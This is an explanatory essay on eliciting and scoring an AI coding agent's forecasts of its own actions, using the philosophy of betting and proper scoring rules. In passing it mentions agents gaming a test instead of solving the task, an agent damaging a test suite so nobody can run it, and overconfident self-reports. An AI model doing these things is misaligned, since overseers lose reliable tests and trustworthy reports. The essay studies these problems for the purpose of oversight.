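# Scoring an AI system's predictions about its own future behaviour

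## What is being scored when an agent forecasts its own action?

A self-forecast is the probability an agent states that it will take a particular action. The agent may be a person or an AI system that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as a program that writes and edits software. To score a self-forecast, someone records the stated probability, watches what the agent does, and computes a number from the two. Meteorologists score rain forecasts in much the same way, but an agent, unlike a weather forecaster, can often bring about what it predicted. The standard tools for measuring belief are bets and scoring rules, which statisticians and philosophers designed mainly with events like rain in mind.

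People want self-forecasts from AI systems for practical reasons. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, begin with a software engineer who wants to know a coding agent's chances of fixing a bug before assigning it. Such forecasts need to be treated with care, since some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent gives a probability at each step that the whole task will succeed, which could let an operator stop a run early if it is likely to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) relates similar estimates to whether an agent declines to act when failure would have serious consequences.

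Those are forecasts of success, which an agent can influence but can't just choose. Forecasts of conduct matter because developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the settings it will meet, and long interactions with tools and other parties are expensive to stage. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that simply asking a model what it would do gives poor evidence, though they note that the limits of testing make this an appealing option. Across nine behavioural evaluations, models' predictions about themselves from a description of the situation correlated with their measured behaviour at only +0.04. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to train models to give better answers, in the hope of catching conduct that is hard to see in a transcript, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task.

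### Credences and fair bets

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Credences can't be observed directly, so philosophers have long linked them to betting. In the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your credence in an event is *p* if *p* units is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

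Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains tomorrow, and a woman would as readily buy it for 90 as sell it for 90. The 200 is the stake and the 90 is the price. The bet is then fair for her, and her betting rate for rain is the price divided by the stake, 90/200 = 0.45. The figures come from Rabinowicz (2002), *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, where they illustrate a bet on any event. If her credence in rain is also 0.45, her expected gain is zero whether she buys or sells. Buying brings her a net 110 with probability 0.45 and loses her 90 with probability 0.55, so she expects to gain 49.5 − 49.5 = 0. At a price of 80 she would expect to make 10 by buying, and at a price of 100 she would expect to make 10 by selling.

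Defining a betting rate for rain requires two idealisations. First, the amounts have to be in units of utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to the bettor. An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and that difference would affect a rate measured in dollars. Second, the rate has to stay the same when the bet grows or shrinks, or there would be no single rate for rain. If 90 is fair for a prize of 200, then 45 must be fair for a prize of 100.

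Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue for a further condition that will matter much more. They say a betting rate matches a credence only if neither the opportunity to bet nor the bet itself bears on the event. The opportunity can be evidence about the event, since a stranger who offers you a bet may know something you don't. The bet can also change the event. Someone who is fairly confident of sleeping well tonight and bets a large sum on it may lie awake because of the bet. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the betting approach in the 1920s, compared this problem to measuring an electric force by introducing a charge, which alters the distribution one wanted to measure. A bet on rain easily meets the condition, as long as the bookmaker has no private forecast.

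### Scoring rules and the Brier score

A bet needs someone to take the other side, and each offer shows only whether the forecaster finds that price acceptable. Under a scoring rule, she states her probability directly and receives a reward calculated from that probability and what happened.

Some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose score equals the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. Suppose her credences are 0.7 for sun, 0.2 for cloud and 0.1 for rain. If she reports them, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so her expected score is 0.7.

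A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting her actual credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses these definitions, while Neyman uses "proper" to mean strictly proper. Strictness matters because a rule that always gives a score of 0 is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

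The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Higher scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a fully confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores −1. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature reverses the sign and treats the score as a loss to minimize, so readers need to check which convention a published score uses.

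The proof that honesty maximises the expected Brier score takes two lines. Let *p* be the forecaster's credence in the event. Then:

Expected score = −*p*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *p*)*x*²

= −(*x* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't contain *x*, so the report doesn't affect it. The term −(*x* − *p*)² is 0 when *x* = *p* and negative otherwise. With a credence of 0.45 in rain, the honest report has an expected score of −0.2475. Reporting 0.6 lowers it to −0.27, and reporting 1 lowers it to −0.55.

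This argument assumes that *p* stays fixed as *x* varies. If reporting 0.9 instead of 0.45 changed how likely the event was, *p* would depend on *x*, the forecaster could influence the term *p*(1 − *p*), and the last step would fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study such forecasts, called performative predictions because they influence the events they are about. For example, savers might read an AI system's public forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Because the probability now depends on the forecast, they use a new standard of honesty, the fixed point, which is a forecast that equals the probability of the event once the forecast has been made.

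### Calibration and accuracy

A long series of forecasts can also be checked for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when events she gives probability *q* happen with frequency *q*. In an example from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days for which she announced a 90% chance of snow. Calibration differs from accuracy, in the sense of a good average score, and a forecaster can have either without the other.

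Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster says 0.3 every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is −0.21. A better-informed forecaster says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and it rains at those frequencies. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he averages −0.09 because his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness, and they note that forecasts taken from the historical record are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. A third forecaster has the same information as the second but rounds it, saying 1 on the quarter of days that look wet and 0 on the others. He is badly calibrated, since it stays dry on a tenth of the days when he was certain of rain, but he averages −0.10, which is still much better than the forecaster who always says 0.3.

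A good average score can also mean that the events were easy to predict. The term *p*(1 − *p*) from the proof is an honest forecaster's expected penalty, which is largest, at 0.25, for an event with even odds and zero for an event that is certain. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across different sets of events. The warning also applies to self-forecasts, because an agent that does the same thing every time is easy to predict, both for itself and for everyone else.

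### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a coding agent has just changed a large program and is choosing between two options, which are acts it can perform. Option A is to run the full test suite, a long series of automatic checks that would show whether the change broke anything. Option B is to skip it. Running the suite is slow, and the agent values A at 6 and B at 10 on its own scale. A developer asks for the probability that the agent will do A. An agent's *act probability* for one of its options is its credence that it will perform that option.

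The numbers 6 and 10 stand for whatever quantity the agent's choices tend to maximise, so using them doesn't assume that a language model has wants in any richer sense. Talking about its credence does assume that the model has explicit beliefs we can ascribe to it, which an honest report would match. Oesterheld and colleagues state this assumption in their own analysis. Leaving aside any bet or score, B is the better act by 4. The agent may still have reason not to answer 0, because it may not have finished comparing the options, or it may have evidence that it doesn't always do what it ranks highest.

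The developer wants the agent to give a high probability when it is going to run the tests and a low one when it isn't. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent that runs the suite on three tasks in ten and answers 0.3 every time is calibrated, but its answers don't help her tell which tasks those will be. Whether a bet or a score can reward more informative answers without also changing what the agent does depends heavily on when she asks and which run of the model will act.

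**The agent is choosing now.** If the developer asks her question at the moment of choice, the agent decides on its forecast and its act together. A bet on A with a net gain of more than 4 makes A the better act, so the bet can bring about the act whose probability it was supposed to measure. A score can do the same if it is large enough relative to the 6 and the 10. This violates the condition for fair bets, that betting must not affect the event, and the premise of the proof, that *p* stays fixed while *x* varies. Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, go further and deny that an agent in this position has any probabilities for its options.

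**The agent will choose later.** The developer could ask at the start of the job, hours before the question of testing comes up. Levi doesn't object to probabilities here. Rabinowicz reports that Levi thinks an agent can predict its own later choices in the same way it predicts other people's. But the bet is still a problem, because an agent that remembers betting on A has an extra reason to do A. Rabinowicz considers a solution in which the agent forgets the bet as soon as it accepts it and learns the result only after acting. A forgotten bet gives the agent no extra reason to do A, so the rate at which it would take the bet can track its credence.

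The assumption that an agent's choice is independent of its earlier forecast is close to fiction for people, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson count it as a heavy idealisation. It is much less far-fetched for a language model, whose behaviour at a given step depends on its weights (the numbers set in training) and the text supplied at that step. An operator can leave the forecast out of that text, but the forecast may still affect the choice through what the agent does in between. For example, an agent that has forecast whether it will run a test suite may write itself a note to run the tests, or damage the suite so that nobody can run it. The assumption therefore holds for later acts only to the extent that someone has also prevented such interference.

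An agent's forecast can be about another run of the same model. The developer asks one run for the probability and has the other do the work without seeing the answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a setup close to this. An "observer" role in the model answers questions about the "assistant" role, and the experimenters keep both the questions and the answers out of the assistant's context. In one part of the training, the observer states a probability that the assistant will show some behaviour on an edited prompt, and its reward is a Brier score against the frequency of that behaviour in sampled responses. Using a frequency instead of a single outcome removes much of the chance variation in the score, and the observer still does best by reporting its honest probability.

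Here the coding agent is in nearly the same position as a weather forecaster. It can't control whether the other run executes the tests, so its report can't affect the outcome and the proof holds in its ordinary form. But the forecast is now about what a copy of the model will do in a given situation. A good score shows knowledge of the model's tendencies, but it doesn't show that the forecasting run could have predicted a choice of its own.

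Even when the forecast and the action come from separate runs, the report may still be evidence about the action, because both runs come from the same model. A run about to report 0.9 might treat this as a sign that the other run will test its work. Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a human parallel, in which a man confident that he is not a gambler is offered a bet on it. Accepting the bet is evidence that he is a gambler, although it doesn't make him one. Under causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause, the forecaster should ignore such evidence. Evidential decision theory values an act by what one could expect on learning that one had performed it, so the forecaster should take the evidence into account. For a forecaster that follows evidential decision theory, the proof therefore needs the stronger premise that its choice of report gives it no new information about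 the other run.

Training can also allow forecasts to influence actions, even when a forecast can't affect the action within a single episode. The observer and the assistant in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* share weights, so each update that rewards a good forecast may also change the behaviour being forecast. The experimenters therefore alternate this training with steps that pull the assistant's outputs back towards those of the original model. Over thousands of rewarded episodes, keeping the forecast from influencing the action depends on how well this correction works.

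## Why does a bet on one's own act fail to measure belief in it?

Two things can go wrong when the developer tries to find the coding agent's betting rate for option A (running the tests) while the agent is still choosing between A and B. *Forcing* occurs when a bet on an act changes which act is best for the agent, so the developer pays for the behaviour she wanted to predict. *Collapse* occurs when the agent's betting rates for its options go to 1 and 0 because it expects to do whatever is best. Keeping the stakes low prevents forcing, which requires a large enough bet, but it doesn't prevent collapse, which can happen with a bet of a penny.

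The philosophers who first raised these problems wanted to show that an agent has no probabilities at all for the options it is choosing among. Their case that the bets fail to measure belief is fairly convincing, but it's less clear that this stronger claim follows.

### Spohn's argument from the net gain

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a model of an agent's decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under the agent's control. One reason he gave was that such probabilities have no use in choosing. His other reason concerned bets. A credence in an act should show in the agent's readiness to bet on it at good enough odds, he wrote, but that readiness depends only on how much the agent would gain. If the gain lifts the act to the top of the agent's ranking, the agent accepts the bet, and otherwise it declines.

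Rabinowicz reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Let *G* be the net gain from winning a bet (the stake minus the price). The coding agent values A at 6 and B at 10. If it bets on A and then runs the tests, it gets 6 + *G*. If it declines the bet and skips the tests, it gets 10. So an agent that is certain to do whatever is best for it should buy any bet on A if *G* is above 4 and decline it if *G* is below 4.

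Suppose the developer offers the agent a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent runs the tests. The net gain is 5, so betting and running the tests is worth 11, and the agent accepts. She then offers a bet that costs 4 and pays 6. The net gain is 2, so betting and running the tests is worth only 8, and the agent declines. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both bets, so an agent with a single betting rate for A would accept both if its rate were above 2/3 and neither if it were below.

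Bets with very different rates can also be equally attractive. A bet that costs 1 and pays 6 has a net gain of 5, and so does one that costs 95 and pays 100. Whatever rate below 1 the developer ascribes to the agent, she can raise the price and the stake together, keeping them 5 apart, until the bet looks overpriced at that rate. The agent will still buy it because the net gain hasn't changed.

The table lists the most the agent would pay for a bet on A at several stakes, and the least it would accept to sell the same bet. The seller collects the price now and pays out the stake if the tests run.

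| Stake | Highest buying price | Buying price ÷ stake | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The buying price is the stake minus 4, or zero if the stake is less than 4. The selling price is zero for any stake, because the agent can keep the payment, skip the tests as it would have done anyway, and never pay out. A betting rate requires the two prices to be equal and to stay in constant proportion to the stake. Neither condition holds when the stake is above 4.

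The buying prices would mislead the developer. If she saw the agent pay 96 for a prize of 100, she might infer that it was 96% sure it would run the tests. It would then run them, so her inference would look accurate, but without the bet it would have skipped them. Checking the forecast against the outcome doesn't expose this effect, which is called forcing.

Spohn said that credences show up in bets with small stakes, so his appeal to a large enough gain is a little puzzling. In the top row of the table, where the stake is 3, no bet can make A the best act, and the buying and selling prices agree. So there is a unique betting rate after all, but it is 0 and would still be 0 if the agent valued A at 1 instead of 6.

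No single stake is small enough to leave every choice unchanged. If the agent valued A at 9.9, a net gain of just over 0.1 would make A the best option. A probability would be most useful to the developer when the options are close, which is also when even a slight reward can change the decision.

### Levi's argument from combined options

Isaac Levi's version doesn't need a bet that is large enough to change the agent's mind. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, asks how much an agent should pay for a bet on the act it already prefers. For the coding agent, that act is B, skipping the tests. While the agent is choosing between A and B, the offer of a bet gives it four combined options instead of two. Here is what they are worth when the bet on B costs 0.95 and pays 1:

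| | Buy the bet on B | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do B (skip) | 10.05 | 10 |
| Do A (test) | 5.05 | 6 |

The best combination is to buy the bet and skip the tests, and this is also true at 0.99 or any other price below the stake. At a price of exactly 1, buying and skipping is worth 10, which is no worse than refusing and skipping. The agent should therefore pay up to the full stake, so its betting rate for B is 1. It should pay nothing for a bet on A, because it can do better by refusing the bet and skipping, so its betting rate for A is 0.

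The bet cannot change which act the agent prefers here, because a stake of 1 can add at most 1 to the value of A, which is behind by 4. A smaller stake would not change the betting rates. The rates would also be the same if the agent valued A at 9, so they show which act it ranks first, but not by how much or how confident the agent is that it will do that act. Levi concludes that if these rates were credences, the agent would be certain that it would choose rationally, and he thinks this would leave the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

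Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the problem to Ramsey's definition of a credence as a disposition to choose some gambles over others. They compare his method to a bank of switches that the agent can set as it likes. Each switch accepts or declines a gamble, and the overall pattern reveals the agent's credences. A gamble on the position of one of those switches only attaches a reward to that position. The agent then chooses whatever gives it the best total payoff, without using any probability for its own choice.

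Ties are a problem for Levi's argument. Suppose the agent values both A and B at 10, and the developer will sell it a bet on either act, but not on both. The agent loses nothing if it pays the full stake for a bet on A and then does A, and the same is true of B. As Rabinowicz points out, Levi's reasoning would then give both acts a betting rate of 1, but two acts that exclude each other can't both have probability 1.

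Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets, since it would be sure to lose one of them. He says a tie fixes only the rate for "A or B", which is 1, and leaves the separate rates open. He is right about buying both bets. But his argument about a preferred act relied on a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an agent would also pay the full stake if offered a single bet on a tied act. This suggests that the method identifies acts the agent would be content to perform, rather than measuring how likely it thinks they are.

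### Can the agent doubt that it will do what is best?

Rabinowicz's main complaint about both arguments is that they don't allow for an agent that is unsure of itself. Spohn's argument requires the agent to be certain that it will run the tests if it buys a sufficiently attractive bet on running them. Being in control of whether it runs them isn't enough to make it certain. As Rabinowicz puts it, "Betting on an action is not the same as deciding to perform it." An agent can be sure that a decision to run the tests would succeed and still be unsure whether it will make that decision after betting.

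The price of the bet matters again if the agent is unsure whether it would run the tests after betting. Suppose it would certainly skip them if it didn't bet, and that this outcome is worth 10. Let *q* be its credence that it would run them if it did bet. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 leaves the agent with 11 if it runs the tests and 0 if it skips them. Buying is worthwhile only if 11*q* is at least 10, which requires a *q* of about 0.91 or more. A bet that costs 1 and pays 6 has the same net gain if the agent runs the tests, but leaves it with 9 if it skips them. Buying is then worthwhile whenever *q* is at least 0.5. An agent with *q* = 0.8 would therefore buy the second bet but not the first, although Spohn's argument implies that it should treat them alike.

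Rabinowicz thinks it would be self-defeating for a defender to stipulate that the agent is certain of its own rationality. If the agent can also work out which act is best, it will be certain of what it is going to do. Philosophers who deny that a deliberating agent assigns probabilities to its own acts generally deny that it can have this certainty too.

Against Levi, he objects that an agent may want a combination without wanting each of its parts. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he isn't willing to accelerate if he doubts whether he will swerve. Similarly, the coding agent may be willing to buy a bet on skipping *and* skip, but not to buy the bet considered by itself. If it is 90% sure that it will skip, a bet that costs 0.95 and pays 1 has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.05, so it should pay at most 0.90.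 When the bet is priced this way, the collapse doesn't occur, and the betting rate equals the agent's credence.

Levi answers that this changes the subject. In his scenario, buying the bet and skipping is a single option, and treating something as an option means being sure of carrying it out if one chooses it, so there is nothing left to doubt. He can make sense of a bet "on its own" only where the agent doesn't control whether A or B happens and can only accept or refuse the bet. The agent may well have a credence in that case, and its betting rate may well reveal it, but the agent isn't deliberating about A and B.

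This disagreement seems to me more about how the agent chooses than about what the bets would show once that is settled.

Levi is right that an agent's betting rates collapse if it decides on the bet and the act together. But if it decides on the bet first and leaves the act open, Rabinowicz is right that it can have doubts about the act, and a betting price can express them. Rabinowicz anticipates most of Levi's answer, including the point that two simultaneous choices by one agent may be a single choice. He finds the answer persuasive about betting rates, partly because of another argument that still applies when the agent keeps the bet and the act apart.

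### The offer changes the probability

This argument, which Rabinowicz builds from Spohn's main idea, doesn't require the agent to be certain of anything. Suppose the coding agent starts with a credence of 0.1 that it will run the tests. The developer then offers the bet that costs 1 and pays 6. The agent thinks it would be 80% likely to run the tests if it bought the bet, and still 10% likely if it didn't. Since the bet is attractive, the agent is 90% confident that it will buy. Its credence in running the tests therefore rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

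An agent with a fixed credence of 0.1 should refuse this bet, because the price is a sixth of the stake, but the coding agent has good reason to accept it, because the offer has already raised its credence. A betting rate is supposed to be a standing disposition to take certain bets if someone offers them, so it can't depend on whether anyone does. If a credence has to match such a rate, the agent has no credence in A.

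Rabinowicz then objects that his own argument proves too much, because it doesn't require the agent to be choosing between A and B now. If the developer offers the bet in the morning and the agent doesn't consider whether to test until the afternoon, the offer raises the agent's credence in the same way. The argument would therefore also rule out credences about one's future acts. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes a similar complaint about Spohn's original argument, in which deliberation plays no part.

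There is a second route to the same result. Buying the bet is something the agent can do in the morning, so it is a current option. If the agent had a credence of 0.73 in running the tests in the afternoon, it could work out its credence in buying the bet from the other numbers:

(0.73 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.9

If the agent has no credence about which of its current options it will take, then it also has none about the afternoon's tests, at least while the offer is open.

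Some philosophers have accepted that the betting argument also rules out probabilities for one's own future acts. Spohn discusses the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes it to express a belief about his circumstances, such as the chance of warm weather or of someone paying him 1,000 marks to do it, rather than a probability for the act. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn later changed his mind and allowed probabilities for future acts. Levi always allowed them, so he can't rely on the betting argument unless someone finds a way to limit it to present choices.

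### Did such bets ever measure credence?

One could also conclude that the bets are at fault. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would expect to still be awake at 5 a.m., and his confidence would drop sharply. It is sensible to conclude that he had a credence about falling asleep before the bet was offered, and that the bet is a bad way to measure it. He thinks the same is true of bets on one's own choices.

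Rabinowicz and Eriksson state this condition on fair bets in general form. It handles forcing well but collapse less well. If the prize for falling asleep were a dollar, Hájek would probably sleep as usual, and the price he would pay for the bet could reveal his credence. Shrinking a bet on skipping the tests doesn't have the same effect, because the agent should still pay the full stake even though the bet doesn't change what it does.

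Hájek's reply covers collapse only with a further step. In Levi's scenario, the agent can't settle on a price for the bet without also settling on an act. Once it has decided to skip the tests, a credence of 1 that it will skip them may be accurate. The bet then records the agent's credence at the end of its deliberation, but the developer wanted to know its credence partway through. On this reading, a betting rate of 1 is no evidence that the agent lacked an intermediate credence a moment earlier.

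Hájek adds that Levi himself doesn't consistently equate credences with betting rates. According to a well-known argument, someone who revises her credences in an unorthodox way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, though each looks fair to her at the time. Levi replied that she would see the loss coming and decline some of the bets. But if she can decline a bet that is fair by her own credences, her betting behaviour no longer matches her credences.

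Levi's position in 2007 is more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. He says he always meant his argument to apply only if credences and betting rates coincide. He also denies that having credences in one's options is incoherent. While deciding whether to run the tests, the coding agent could have a credence of 0.3 that it will, but Levi calls such credences "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned." He rules out using them to calculate the expected value of a bet or an act.

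These papers disagree less about betting than their titles suggest. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, and concludes that credences and betting rates are less tightly connected than people had assumed. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says the failure of wagers shows only that act probabilities are hard to measure. Liu and Price agree that Ramsey's model, where a credence just is a disposition to choose gambles, excludes act probabilities, and that other models can include them. None of them thinks that an ordinary bet would give the developer the system's credence in its own act. A scoring rule doesn't obviously do better, since a proper score works like a bundle of small bets at different prices.

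### A bet the agent forgets

Rabinowicz looks for unusual bets that might still measure an agent's belief about its own act. One is a bet that the agent forgets as soon as it accepts. He introduces this bet so that the argument about offers does not rule out credences in future acts.

Suppose that in the morning the coding agent has a credence of 0.3 that it will run the tests in the afternoon. A bet that costs 3 and pays 10 is fair for it, since 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0, and so is a bet that costs 300 and pays 1,000. The afternoon agent doesn't know about the prize, so even a large one can't tempt it to run the tests. There is therefore no forcing, and the morning agent's betting rate is the same at every stake. Collapse doesn't occur either, because the morning agent can't choose the bet and the act together. Its rate will be 0 or 1 only if it is certain of what it will do later.

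The obvious objection is that nobody makes bets like this, and it seems strange to define real beliefs in terms of fictional bets. Rabinowicz replies on behalf of his opponents that the betting approach always relied on some fiction. Even measuring a belief about rain requires a bookmaker with no private information, or perhaps a random device that generates the offers. A fiction may be good enough if it describes a logical possibility.

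Making the agent forget the bet protects credences about its later acts, but it does not give its present options a betting rate. An agent that decides on the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget. The developer could insert a short gap between the bet and the act and erase the agent's memory of the bet during it. But she would then be measuring a credence about a choice that was still in the future when the agent bet, even if only by a second. The argument from offers therefore still shows that present options lack betting rates, although Rabinowicz initially raises the loss of that argument as a drawback of the repair.

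### A commitment to buy or sell

The other repair, which Rabinowicz calls a betting commitment, is for present options. The developer names a price *C* and a stake *S* for a bet on A. If the agent accepts, it must buy or sell the bet, whichever she requires, without knowing in advance which it will be. A buyer has a reason to run the tests, and a seller has a reason not to. His idea is that an agent with no clue about its role has no extra reason to run the tests or to skip them.

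Rabinowicz represents the agent's ignorance by the whole range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, that the developer will make it buy, because having "no clue" is different from giving each outcome a 50% chance. For how such an agent chooses, he borrows a rule that Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed in 1982. The agent works out the expected utility of each choice under every probability in the range, finds the lowest value for each choice, and picks the choice whose lowest value is highest.

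Let P(A) be the agent's act probability for A. Buying the bet is worth P(A)*S* − *C* on average, and selling it is worth the opposite, *C* − P(A)*S*. If *p* is the probability of having to buy, the commitment is worth:

*p*(P(A)*S* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)(*C* − P(A)*S*)

= (2*p* − 1)(P(A)*S* − *C*)

As *p* runs from 0 to 1, the factor 2*p* − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the commitment has a negative value at one end of the range unless P(A)*S* = *C*. Refusing is worth 0 for every *p*. The rule therefore allows the agent to accept only if P(A)*S* = *C*, that is, if the price divided by the stake equals P(A).

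For example, if P(A) = 0.3 and the stake is 10, the agent can accept a price of 3. It would lose 1 on average by buying at 4 or selling at 2. The developer could try different prices to find the one the agent accepts, then calculate P(A) from it.

The derivation works, but the claim that the commitment gives the agent no extra motive looks doubtful if the agent uses the same cautious rule to choose its act. With a price of 16 and a stake of 20, an agent that runs the tests ends up with 10 as a buyer and 2 as a seller. If it skips them, it ends up with −6 as a buyer and 26 as a seller. Under the rule, the agent compares the worst cases, 2 and −6, and runs the tests, although skipping them was better by 4 before the commitment. So a large commitment can still force the act, though in this example a stake of 4 or less would not, whatever the price.

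The betting rate can still collapse when the commitment is small. The derivation uses P(A) to value the commitment, as though the agent were going to find out what it does. Levi would say that a deliberating agent chooses the commitment and the act together. Accepting the commitment and skipping the tests then has a worst case of 10 − *C*, because the agent might have to buy a bet on A that it will lose. Refusing the commitment and skipping the tests is worth 10. The agent should therefore refuse at every price above zero, which again gives a rate of 0 for A. The commitment helps only an agent that can already consider a bet separately from its act, and Levi and Rabinowicz disagree about whether a deliberating agent can do that.

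Rabinowicz has a different reason for not recommending the commitment as a practical method, which is that people almost always have some inkling of what the other party wants, and any inkling brings the motive back. If the coding agent assigns a definite probability *p* to having to buy, running the tests instead of skipping them changes the expected payoff of the commitment by (2*p* − 1)*S*, where *S* is the stake. If *p* is 60%, a stake of 25 adds 5 to the value of running the tests, which is enough to make running them the better act.

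The developer could remove the agent's motive by announcing that a fair coin will decide who buys. But the motive and the informativeness of the price both depend on the factor 2*p* − 1, which is then zero. The commitment is worth nothing at any price, so the agent's willingness to accept it gives no information about P(A).

The result also depends on the cautious rule, which is controversial. Rabinowicz notes that under Levi's own rule for such cases, the agent would refuse even at the fair price. The agent first selects the choices that maximise expected utility under at least one probability in the range, which here include both accepting and refusing, and then picks the one with the better worst outcome. It can't lose anything by refusing, but by accepting it could lose *C* as a buyer or *S* − *C* as a seller. Rabinowicz still maintains that an agent can have probabilities for its current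 options, though he concedes that eliciting them might be impossible in practice.

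## What does a proper scoring rule reward when the forecaster can affect the act?

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the report can't change the probability of the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, requiring that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A coding agent that forecasts whether it will run tests can violate this assumption in two ways. The agent may choose the act along with the report, or its report may only make the act somewhat more or less likely.

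If the agent chooses the report and the act together, it does best under the Brier score by reporting accurately, and the score doesn't change which act is best. But if its report only shifts the probability of the act, it usually does best by reporting a probability it knows is wrong.

### A score as a bundle of bets

Let *p* now be the probability that the agent reports for option A (running the tests), and let *y* be 1 if it does A and 0 if it does B (skipping them). The Brier score is −(*p* − *y*)². Since *y* is always 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and expanding the square gives:

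−(*p* − *y*)² = (2*py* − *p*²) − *y*

The part in brackets is the profit on a bundle of small bets. Imagine that the developer offers tiny bets on A at every price between 0 and 1, and that the agent buys all those priced below its report. A bet with price *c* and a stake of 1 makes a profit of *y* − *c*. If the stakes add up to 2 per unit of price, the total profit is:

∫₀ᵖ 2(*y* − *c*) d*c* = 2*py* − *p*²

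An agent that reports 0.9 would gain 0.99 from these bets by running the tests and lose 0.81 by skipping them.

This *bets-only score* is strictly proper for outside events. If a forecaster's credence in rain is *q* and she reports *p*, her expected score is 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)², which is highest only when *p* = *q*. The Brier score also subtracts *y*, but the expected value of that term is −*q* whatever she reports, so she would report the same probability of rain under either score. When *y* records the agent's own act, however, subtracting it takes 1 point off the agent's score if it runs the tests.

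Betting gives another way to see what the charge does. Apart from a constant of ½, the Brier score equals the profit from buying bets on A at every price below *p* and selling them at every price above *p*, this time with stakes of 1 per unit of price. An agent that reports 0.9 buys stakes of 0.9 and sells stakes of 0.1, leaving a net bet of 0.8 on running the tests. A report of 0.5 leaves no net bet.

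### Choosing the report and the act together

Suppose the agent maximises the value of its act plus *w* times its score, where *w* is the weight of the score. As before, running the tests is worth 6 and skipping them is worth 10. An agent that chooses the report and the act together will never pair an act with an inaccurate report, because it could correct the report at no cost. Leaving randomising aside, it has two candidates:

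| | Value of the act | Bets-only score × *w* | Brier score × *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 and run the tests | 6 | *w* | 0 |
| Report 0 and skip the tests | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Under the bets-only score, running the tests is worth 6 + *w* in total, so the score leads the agent to choose A once *w* exceeds 4, the same threshold as for the net gain in Spohn's bet. Under the Brier score, the agent skips the tests and reports 0 however large *w* is. So two scores that work identically for forecasts of rain can lead the agent to opposite acts.

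The Brier score avoids forcing here because a correct, fully confident forecast earns the same score for either act. It doesn't avoid collapse, since the agent bases its report of 0 on its decision to skip the tests. The report is still useful to the developer as an accurate warning that the agent is about to skip them.

### Choosing the act after the report

Suppose the agent expects the test suite to be quick when it reports in the morning, and gives A, running the tests, a probability of 0.9. In the afternoon it discovers that the suite is slow, and that running it is worth only 6, while skipping it is worth 10. If the Brier score has weight *w*, the agent gets 6 − 0.01*w* by running the tests and 10 − 0.81*w* by skipping them. Running them reduces the penalty by 0.8*w*, which outweighs the 4 points lost by not skipping them once *w* exceeds 5. With a weight of 8, the agent gets 5.92 by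 running the tests and 3.52 by skipping them, so it runs them, although it would skip them if its forecast were not scored.

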